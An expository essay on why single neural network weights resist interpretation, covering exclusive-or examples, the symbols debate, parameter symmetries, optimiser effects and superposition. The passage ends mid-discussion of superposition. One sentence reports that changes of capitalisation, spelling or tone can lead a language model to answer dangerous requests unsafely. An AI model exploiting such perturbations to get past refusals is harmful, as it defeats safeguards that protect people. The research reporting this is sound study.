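# Why single neural network weights are hard to interpret, and how to judge whether a network's answer is right

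## Weights, symbols and two separate difficulties

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, its weights. An automatic procedure called training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks generate text and software, classify images and steer machines. The larger ones have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025).

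Artificial intelligence also has an older tradition, which works with logical formulas, rules and plans. Every part of a formula has a meaning that someone fixed in advance, and a reader who doubts a conclusion can check the steps that led to it. A network's answer comes with no comparable steps to check. Even if the weights are open to inspection, a reader cannot tell what a value such as 0.0173 is for by looking at it. A full explanation of what it is for still might not settle whether the network's answer is true. These two difficulties are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

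### How a network computes and learns

Connectionism is the older name for the study of neural networks as models of the mind. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) describes a network in terms that still apply. A network consists of simple units, each with a number called its activation. Connections run from one unit to another, each with a strength called its weight. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them. If a unit has activation 3 and the weight is −2, its influence on the next unit is −6. The receiving unit adds up these influences and a constant of its own (the offset, or bias), then passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function to get its own activation. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

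Designers usually arrange the units in layers. The input sets the activations of the first layer, the last layer gives the output, and the layers in between are called "hidden". Each layer's activations x′ are calculated from those of the layer before it by x′ = f(Ax + b), where x is the list of activations in the earlier layer, A is the table (matrix) of weights between the two layers, b is the list of offsets and f is the nonlinear function. Without f, two successive layers could be replaced by one, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

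Training requires a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, called the loss. Backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. No one decides what a given weight should stand for.

Language models predict the next word or word fragment (token) of a text. They usually train on cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Cross-entropy is measured in nats, and a model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 nats on that token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Researchers use it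 to compare a model's predictions before and after a change such as ablation, which means removing a part of the model, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring the effect on the output. Most large language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and layers that process each position separately. At each position, a transformer keeps a running list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its result back to it.

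### One function in two notations

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network with two hidden units, h1 and h2, computes it:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

All four weights into the hidden units are 1, the unit h2 has an offset of −1, and the two weights into the output are 1 and −2. The logical formula for the same function is (x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2). Here are all four cases, with the network on the left and the formula on the right.

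| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | x1 or x2 | x1 and x2 | whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true | false | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true | false | true |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | true | true | false |

In the top three rows, the input to h2 is −1 or 0, so h2 is 0 and the output equals h1. In the bottom row, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0.

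In the formula, "or" gives true unless both sides are false, "and" gives true only if both sides are true, and "not" swaps true and false. These definitions hold in every formula, so anyone who knows them can work out the meaning of the whole from the way the parts fit together. This property is called compositionality.

The weight −2, by contrast, specifies only that some value is multiplied by −2 and passed on. Its effect depends on other numbers in the network, as we can see by keeping the weight fixed and changing only the offset of h2. With the offset at −1, the weight cancels the surplus that arises when both inputs are on. With the offset at 0, h2 always equals h1, and the network outputs minus the sum of its inputs: 0, −1, −1, −2. With the offset at −2, h2 is zero in all four cases, so the weight has no effect and the network just adds its inputs.

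Training would arrive at −2 without using any description of what the weight is for. Suppose every other value is already set and this weight is −1.5. The network then gets three cases right, because h2 is 0 in them, but outputs 0.5 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.25 in that case, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. A step of half the slope takes the weight from −1.5 to −2, which brings the error to zero. Real training moves all the weights at once, and from a different start it might reach quite different numbers that compute the same function.

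Smolensky proposed viewing every connection as a soft constraint. A positive weight from unit a to unit b means "if a is active, b should be too", and the size of the weight is the strength of the constraint. Unlike a hard rule, a soft constraint has no consequences by itself, because the others can always override it. Only the entire set implies anything. He added that the correct value of one weight therefore typically depends on all the other weights.

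The exclusive-or network, however, can be read. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. The unit h2 is 1 only when both are on, so on these inputs it computes "and", which is also the product of x1 and x2. The network therefore computes x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, where the −2 cancels the count of two when both inputs are on. The network does not copy the formula part for part, because h1 reaches 2 in the last row and so no unit computes "or". Weights are therefore not inherently meaningless. A reader can consider six weights and an offset together and try every possible input, but neither is feasible with a billion weights. Large networks are also harder to read because of superposition, which means that they store more features than they have dimensions to keep them apart.

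### Platzer's two claims

In *Intersymbolic AI* (2024), André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, contrasts symbolic AI, in which people compose meaningful building blocks into a whole, with subsymbolic AI, in which the individual blocks have no clear meaning but the whole still has an effect. Logic is his purest example of symbolic AI, and neural networks are his standard example of subsymbolic AI. He argues for combining the two kinds of AI.

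He illustrates the symbolic side with the formula (rain → wet) ∧ ¬wet → ¬rain, which means that if rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. The premise "rain → wet" excludes only rain with a dry road. The premise "¬wet" excludes every situation with a wet road, which leaves only a dry road without rain. The reasoning is valid whatever "rain" and "wet" refer to, because it uses only the meanings of the arrow, the "and" and the "not".

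Platzer would, however, use a neural network to judge whether the road in a photograph is wet. He claims that a person would struggle to explain the meaning and justification of a single weight picked arbitrarily from the middle of a network. He also claims that it is exceedingly difficult to know whether a particular answer from a network is right. He argues that both difficulties arise because a network's outputs are a product of its training examples, and the network does not work by combining many small parts with clear meanings.

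He illustrates the claim about answers with an example. Suppose a network learns to label photographs as "raining" or "not raining", but all the rainy pictures in its training set show night and all the dry ones show day. The network may label every training picture correctly by detecting darkness. The usual precaution of testing the network on pictures held back from training fails here, because those pictures come from the same collection and have the same flaw.

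*Intersymbolic AI* is a perspective piece, and Platzer offers no measurements for either claim. The claim about weights concerns how much a person can manage, so it must be a matter of degree, and the exclusive-or network is an easy case. The claim about answers seems too broad as he words it, because some answers are very easy to judge.

A network's answer can be verifiable even when nobody can interpret its weights. If a network outputs that 8051 is 83 times 97, a reader can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, without learning anything about the weights. Similarly, if a network outputs a formal proof, a separate program can check it.

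Conversely, someone can understand every weight in a network and still not know whether its answers are right. For example, the exclusive-or network might be used to predict whether a staircase lamp is lit, given the positions of the switches at the top and bottom. In many houses the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up, and the network is right in all four cases. In a house where the switches are wired in series, the lamp is lit only when both are up, and the network is wrong in three of the four cases. The weights are the same in either house, so someone has to look at the lamp to find out whether the network is right.

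Neither claim entails the other, but understanding a network's weights could still help us judge its answers. An engineer who found from the weights that the rain classifier responds to darkness could predict, before seeing any failures, that it will go wrong on rainy afternoons. The engineer still couldn't tell from this alone whether the label "raining" is correct for a particular night-time photograph, since it does rain on some nights.

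In a related argument, Smolensky had held that a network's internal state represents the world correctly to the extent that the network meets its goals, for instance by making correct predictions. When the network fails, we generally cannot attribute the failure to a particular state or part, because each state belongs to a large causal system. We can see success or failure in the output, but tracing it to internal causes is a separate and harder task.

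### What readable parts do not guarantee

Symbolic systems can also be hard to interpret, so they are not free of both difficulties. Platzer himself says that their parts are interpretable "at least in principle although not necessarily at the full required scale".

The most obvious obstacle is length. His list of logic's achievements includes computer-supported proofs of the four colour theorem and of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. It also includes extraordinarily large satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. A person can read every step of a formal proof, but reading a million steps at ten seconds each would take almost four months without sleep, and the reader would hardly understand why the theorem holds. In practice, people accept such a proof because they trust the program that checked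 it.

Rule bases have a different problem. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies. This conclusion fails if Tweety is a penguin, and Platzer adds that the correction fails if the penguin has found a jet pack. Each rule is clear, but a reader can't tell from the rule about birds whether an exception elsewhere in the base cancels it. A base of 10,000 rules contains about 50 million pairs that might interact in this way. Nonmonotonic logics, in which later information can overturn an earlier conclusion, handle such cases but, Platzer concedes, lose some of the strengths of classical logic. A rule in such a system starts to resemble Smolensky's soft constraint, because its consequences depend on everything else in the base, even though its words keep their meaning.

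Valid inference can also lead to a wrong conclusion when a premise is false. The rain formula, "if it rains, the road is wet", is false of a stretch of road under a bridge, which can stay dry in the rain. Applied to that dry road, the formula leads by valid inference to the conclusion that it is not raining, even when it is. Sound rules of proof guarantee correct conclusions only from correct premises, and logic alone cannot establish whether a premise about the world is correct. If a camera and a neural network supply the observation "not wet", the conclusion is no more certain than the network's label. Symbolic systems therefore also face the difficulty of knowing whether an answer is right when their answers are about the world. Their advantage is that they confine the possible errors to the premises, so someone who disputes the conclusion about the bridge can tell which premise to dispute.

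### The dispute over symbols since 1988

Platzer's contrast goes back to an older debate in cognitive science about whether a system without symbols could think at all. Smolensky, who argued for networks, held that everyday concepts are represented by patterns of activation spread over many units, and that each unit takes part in many patterns. A single unit stands for something finer than a word. In a model of English past tenses, which he cites, one of the features was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", a property of sequences of sounds. He called this the subconceptual level, and his central hypothesis was that intuitive thinking can generally be described completely, formally and precisely only at this level. Concepts and rules can still describe the system, but only incompletely or approximately. He compared the relation between the two levels of description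 to that between quantum and classical mechanics.

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known opposing case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A", and the rule works on any expression of that form, however complicated. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". No part of the "A and B" node means A. The only relation between the two nodes is causal, and training created it because the two had tended to occur together.

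They also warn that the label on a node plays no role in how the network operates, and this applies equally to present-day attempts to read networks. The label "and" may be apt for h2 in the exclusive-or network, but the network would run identically with any other word or with none. By contrast, a machine with a tape operates on the symbols written there, so changing them changes what it does.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from what they call systematicity: anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising entries in a phrase book might well understand only one of them, but ordinary speakers do not have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by constituent structure together with compositionality, the principle that a word makes approximately the same contribution to the meaning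 of every expression in which it occurs. The two sentences consist of the same parts, so whoever can understand one can understand the other. A network might be able to handle both, but being a network does not guarantee that it can.

Smolensky replied that the argument applies only to networks in which one unit stands for one concept. His counterexample builds on a suggestion by Pylyshyn. Subtracting the activation pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee should leave a representation of coffee, including features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a different remainder. The pattern therefore has parts that correspond to concepts, but those parts have blurred edges and change with context. The coffee patterns from different contexts share a family resemblance, which Smolensky considered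 enough for them to play the role that an identical symbol plays in a classical system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think that a set of features could represent how the parts of a thought are related. If "John loves Mary" is the set {John as agent, loves, Mary as patient}, then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" is a set of six features, and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" is exactly the same set. Telling them apart requires features like "agent of a loving of Mary", and soon there are about as many basic features as there are sentences. The alternative is to give the features an internal grammar, which makes them symbols again. Fodor and Pylyshyn did allow that a network could implement a classical symbolic system, and recommended that connectionists see their work as studying such implementations. The main question is therefore whether approximate constituents that shift with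 context can account for the regularity of thought. Neither text settles it, and the first doubt on Smolensky's own list was whether networks were powerful enough for high-level tasks at all.

The replies disputed different premises. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to the many attempts to build structured representations into networks, and concluded that structure could not be the main disagreement between the two camps. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that the argument also counts against classical theories. A machine that computes over meaningful symbols such as "John", "loves" and "Mary" may be able to form "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", depending on its program. Compositional symbols therefore do not entail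 systematicity, and a classical theory has to add that assumption just as a connectionist theory does.

The performance of large networks changed the debate. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now show the abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn took as signs of symbols. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a syntactic structure not found in any sentence in its training data. Image generators can produce a picture of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Griffiths and colleagues give more weight to scale and meta-learning than to newer network designs alone, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data have still failed to generalise systematically. In meta-learning, a network practises on a long series of small learning problems and so gets better at generalising from few examples. They also report that a change of capitalisation,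 spelling or tone can still lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which looks piecemeal rather than systematic.

Their resolution relies on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. They propose that symbolic systems describe the problem, while networks approximate the solution by other means after training on language, computer code and mathematics, all generated by symbolic systems. This seems a fair reading of the behaviour, but it leaves Fodor and Pylyshyn's question open. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that the two defined compositionality as a property of the representations, so systematic output cannot establish it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) illustrates this with a language of exactly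 four sentences: a relates to a, a to b, b to a, and b to b. A mind that stored the four as a list would behave perfectly, but nothing in the list would explain why it has those four and no others. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) goes further and denies, in its subtitle, that networks have yet reached human-like systematic compositionality.

It is still unsettled whether large networks come to implement something like symbolic systems, and the answer matters to anyone trying to interpret one. If a network does, its parts have stable meanings at some level of description, and careful investigation could find them. If Smolensky was right, a network has only approximate parts, and any account in terms of concepts will leave something unexplained. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, and they want researchers to look inside networks to find out where. On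 either view, the things that might have meanings are units and patterns of activation, so none of these arguments gives a reason to expect a single weight to have a meaning.

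## Reading a weight from its numerical value

The simplest way to interpret a weight, taking its size as the strength of the connection, is unreliable because the same network can be written with different weights. In the exclusive-or network, the weight from h2 to the output is −2, so that connection looks like the strongest, but we can write the same network with −0.2 in that position.

### Rescaling and reordering units

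Multiply both weights into h2 and its offset by 10, and divide the weight out of it by 10:

h2 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)

y = h1 − 0.2·h2

When both inputs are 1, h2 is now 10 instead of 1, and 0.2 × 10 subtracts the same 2 from h1 as before. In the other three cases, h2 is still 0. The outputs also agree for fractional inputs, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z) for every z. Any positive factor would work in place of 10, but a negative factor would make ReLU pass inputs it used to set to 0. Rescaling can therefore give the weight any size, but it can't change its sign.

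Swapping h1 and h2, along with all their weights, doesn't change the output either. The output is the same sum with its terms reordered, but the first weight in the output's list is now −2 instead of 1. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change to the parameters that leaves the network's output the same for every input.

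The n units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count 10^3498 orderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units, compared with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Each ReLU unit can also be rescaled by any positive factor α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this rescaling as (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), where w is the unit's incoming weights, b its offset and a its outgoing weights.

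With some other nonlinear functions, such as tanh, even the sign of a weight is arbitrary. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). We can reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, and of its offset, without changing the network's output. A layer of ten tanh units has 10! possible orderings and 2^10 possible choices of sign, which together give about 3.7 billion equivalent versions.

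Hecht-Nielsen described the reordering symmetry in 1990. In 1992, Sussmann proved that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units determines its weights, except for the order and signs of the units. Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks under certain conditions. They treated the inputs as complex numbers and showed that the points where the output breaks down contain nearly complete information about the architecture and weights.

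Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when reordering and rescaling can't turn one network's weights into the other's, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025). For example, the unit ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x whether a and b are both 0 or a is 0 and b is −1, but no rescaling turns one pair into the other. For networks with a single hidden layer, the survey cites a proof that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two units switch on at exactly the same boundary. The proof covers the exclusive-or network, because h1 switches on when x1 + x2 passes 0 and h2 when it passes 1.

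The proof assumes that the networks agree on all inputs, including fractions. If we only require the right answers for zeros and ones, there is much more freedom. Here is another network that computes exclusive-or:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

It gives the correct output in all four cases, but it has no weight of −2, no offsets and no unit that computes "and". The two networks' outputs differ only on inputs that the logical function does not cover. If both inputs are 0.5, the original outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. So we can't infer that a network contains a weight that cancels a surplus just because it has learned exclusive-or.

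### Attention and the residual stream

Transformers allow changes that alter many weights at once. An attention layer has several heads, each of which controls how much information one position in the text takes from another. The head multiplies the activations at the receiving position by a query matrix W_Q and those at the other position by a key matrix W_K, which gives two short lists of numbers called the query and the key. Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores for all positions into shares that add up to 1. The head uses these shares to average lists produced by a value matrix W_V, then multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream.

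Suppose the query is (3, 1) and the key is (2, 5). The score is 3·2 + 1·5 = 11. We can change W_Q so that the first entry of every query becomes the sum of the two old entries, and change W_K so that the second entry of every key becomes the old second entry minus the first. The query is then (4, 1), the key is (2, 3), and the score is still 4·2 + 1·3 = 11. The contributions of the two entries have changed from 6 and 5 to 8 and 3, but this can't affect any later computation, because the query and key are used only to compute the score.

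This works for any invertible matrix M, one whose effect another matrix can undo. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the change as W_Q → W_Q·M and W_K → W_K·M^(−T), where M^(−T) is the transposed inverse of M. If queries and keys each have 64 entries, M contains 4,096 numbers that anyone could choose almost freely. The value and output matrices have the same freedom between them.

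Some designs restrict the choice of the invertible matrix M. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they must all use the same M. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, under full-rank assumptions and once corresponding heads are matched, these matrices account for every equivalent setting of such a layer. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position, also restricts M. It doesn't affect the value and output matrices, because they act on the shares the head has already computed.

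An attention head may also contain numbers that have no effect on any output. One example is a fixed offset added to every key when there is no rotary encoding. The offset changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its result. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) includes this case in a list of symmetries and the components responsible for them.

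If layers only multiplied the residual stream by matrices, any invertible change of coordinates would be possible, because each matrix could be adjusted to compensate. However, most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the activations by their root mean square, which depends on the length of the activation vector. Rotations and reflections preserve this length, so they remain possible as long as all layers share the same one. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean, which depends slightly on the choice of coordinates. Li and Shen describe an exact conversion from LayerNorm to RMSNorm that moves the extra steps into the neighbouring matrices.

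Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried such a rotation on a trained language model that uses a version of RMSNorm. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, which changed practically every weight in those matrices. The model's loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by much less than it varies between training runs from different random starts.

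The table lists the main cases. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that the more a component treats its coordinates separately, the fewer changes it permits. GELU, in the top row, is a smooth variant of ReLU.

| Part of the network | Changes that preserve the function | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with GELU | reordering units | GELU acts on each unit separately |
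| Hidden layer with tanh | reordering units, reversing a unit's signs | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| Hidden layer with ReLU | reordering units, rescaling each by a positive factor | ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c |
| Query and key matrices of a head | inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse | the scores depend only on the product |
| Value and output matrices of a head | inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse | the output depends only on the product |
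| Residual stream with RMSNorm | one rotation or reflection and one overall scale, shared by all layers | RMSNorm removes scale and preserves rotation |

### How the optimiser favours some coordinates

Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out after training, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues built on this finding and measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. The kurtosis of their model's activations was far above 3 in the coordinates in which the model stores them, and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

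They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, because the extreme values persisted without it, and they found strong evidence against rounding errors. That left the optimiser, which turns the slope of the loss into a change in each weight. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's slopes have been. If two weights have slopes of 3 and 4, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same slope becomes 5 and 0, Adam changes only one of them, which moves the network in a different direction.

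Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each rule. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, though gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, but one small model is too little evidence for that. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) also supports this explanation, because it found that a variant of Adam that keeps its running measures in a rotated basis almost eliminated the extreme values.

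The effect extends to what the network learns. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation between their query and key matrices. Under gradient descent, the copies remained equivalent up to numerical noise. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56% relative to the size of the matrices.

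A trained transformer's coordinates are therefore not purely arbitrary, and an unusually large value in one of them is informative, though primarily about the training procedure. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need the favoured coordinates to work.

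### What stays the same

In the exclusive-or network, the product of the weights along the path from x1 through h2 to the output is 1·(−2) = −2 in the original and 10·(−0.2) = −2 in the rescaled copy. Rescaling a ReLU unit can't change this product because the factor that multiplies the incoming weight also divides the outgoing one. Reordering the units changes the path's indices but not its product. For an attention head, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) identifies the corresponding quantities as the combined query–key matrix and the combined value–output matrix. Researchers obtain virtual weights by multiplying a matrix that writes to the residual stream by one that reads from it, and a rotation of the stream cancels in this product.

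Another option is to agree on a standard form, such as rescaling every ReLU unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. The incoming weights of h2 are (1, 1), with length 1.41, so the outgoing weight becomes −2 × 1.41 = −2.83. In the rescaled copy, the length is 14.1 and the outgoing weight becomes −0.2 × 14.1, which is also −2.83. The two copies now agree, and sorting the units by a fixed rule would remove the remaining choice of order. But −2.83 depends on three of the original weights, so it no longer describes a single weight. Because a weight's effect depends on other weights in this way, its raw size is a poor guide to its importance unless the scales of the units are known.

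### Aligning separately trained networks

Symmetry also complicates comparisons between two networks. If we average the weights of the exclusive-or network and its copy with h1 and h2 exchanged, position by position, both hidden units become ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and both outgoing weights become −0.5. The averaged network outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for the four cases, so it is wrong in three of them, although both original networks are right in all four. If we exchange the copy's units back before averaging, the average is the original network.

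Ainsworth and colleagues used this idea to test how much two separately trained networks have in common. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts, reordered the units of one to match the other, and mixed their weights in varying proportions. They then measured the loss barrier, which is the highest loss of any mixture minus the average loss of the two originals. They matched units by similar activations, by similar weights, or by learning the matching through training. Reordering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next, so finding the best matching by weights is intractable in general, but an approximate method that handles one layer at a time ran in seconds.

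On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier completely. Pairing by weights also removed it for wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On the larger ImageNet collection, the barrier fell by 67%. The methods failed to remove the barrier for narrow networks and for networks early in training. These failures do not prove that no suitable ordering exists, because there are far too many orderings to try. However, the researchers also constructed a pair of artificial solutions that no ordering can connect, so the successes seem to depend on training and not only on the architecture.

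Reordering alone is not enough to align transformers. Li and Shen aligned pairs of Pythia language models, a public family in several sizes. For the version with 160 million parameters, mixing the raw weights gave a barrier of 6.28. Matching by weights, including a rotation of the residual stream, lowered it only to 6.04. They then adjusted the rotations and the matrices inside the attention heads of both models by training on text to reduce the loss of the mixtures, and the barrier fell to 0.18. For the version with a billion parameters, it fell from 4.60 to 0.23. The barrier remained much higher for OLMo-7B, a model from a different family, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, the random start and the course of optimisation may matter as well as size.

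A low barrier means that two networks have equivalent versions whose mixtures also work. It does not show that individual weights match, especially when researchers have trained the alignment to make the mixtures work. But when alignment lowers the barrier from 6.28 to 0.18 without changing what either model computes, the original barrier must have come largely from the choice of coordinates. There is no reason to expect the weight in row 17, column 40 of one model to correspond to the weight in the same position in another, so comparing individual weights makes sense only after alignment.

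### The comparison with renamed variables

A weight can still have a meaning even though these symmetries let us change it at will. Computer programs allow similar changes. A programmer can rename the variables in "total = price + shipping" to get "a = b + c", and the program runs exactly as before. The program could also store prices in cents instead of euros and divide by 100 at the end, which corresponds to rescaling weights. The variable for the price still has a role after either change. Platzer's formula about rain and wet roads also stays valid if we write p and q for its two terms, so symmetry can't be what makes weights harder to read than symbols.

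In every rescaled or reordered copy of the exclusive-or network, one unit is active only when both inputs are 1, and its outgoing weight removes the surplus. A reader who has the other weights can work out what this weight does, whether its value is −2 or −0.2. Symmetry therefore shows that a weight's role depends on the other weights, but not whether people can understand that role.

The analogy is less reassuring for query and key matrices. Inserting an invertible matrix mixes their entries, as if a programmer had replaced the variables "price" and "shipping" with "price plus shipping" and "shipping" and rewritten every later line to suit. No variable holds the price any more, although the program can still recover it by subtraction. A head's scores are the same for every such mixture, so its function gives no reason to assign a particular role to one entry of W_Q. The role belongs to the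 combined query–key matrix. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) adds that equivalence depends on the stage at which we compare two heads, since they can have different queries and keys but be identical from the scores onwards. A ReLU layer resists this kind of mixing because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately.

Removing the arbitrary choices in its weights would not make a large network readable. Sussmann proved that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units determines its weights, except for the order of the hidden units and the signs of their weights. A convention for order and sign would give each such function a unique list of weights, but it would not explain what any of them does.

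## Reading a weight when features share dimensions

Superposition makes individual weights hard to interpret in any coordinate system. When features outnumber dimensions, they have to share dimensions, so a weight attached to one dimension acts on several features at once.

### Polysemantic units

Many units in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* discusses a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A positive weight from this unit to a later one raises the later unit's input for both cats and cars, so someone who knows only that the unit responds to cats will misread the weight.

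A unit can be polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose two units store two features, the first as the activations (0.71, 0.71) and the second as (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the coordinates by 45° gives each feature its own unit. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, one where the network represents features nonlinearly and one where it combines parts without having features at all. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by directions rather than units. They define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder, meaning any procedure that calculates feature values from activations, can still recover each feature's value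 to a stated tolerance.

The idea of superposition is older, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration in a trained network. They generated artificial inputs in which each number was the value of one feature. They trained a small network to compress the list of features x into a shorter list of activations, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the network kept only the five most important features when all 20 were usually active (nonzero). When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored more than five in overlapping directions. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

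### Three and five features in a plane

The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If both have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. The most even arrangement puts them 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and every pair then overlaps by −0.5.

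The first activation in this arrangement is x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x3. If a later unit receives it through a weight of 2, that weight applies to all three features, adding 2 to the unit's input when the first is active and subtracting 1 for each of the others that is active.

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction. The table gives the results for three features spaced 120° apart and five features spaced 72° apart. In both cases, an active feature has the value 1 and all offsets are 0.

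| Arrangement | Active features | Values before ReLU | Values after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features | 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 features | 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 features | 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 features | 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 5 features | 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, it interferes negatively with the other two, and ReLU correctly sets their readings to 0. When two are active, each reduces the other's reading from 1 to 1/2. ReLU doesn't correct this because the readings are still positive. When all three are active, their directions cancel and none of them can be recovered.

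With five features, neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31, and ReLU does not remove positive values. A single active feature therefore produces a weak reading for both of its neighbours, although both are absent. When features 1 and 3 are active, feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62 even though it is absent. That is more than three times the reading of either active feature.

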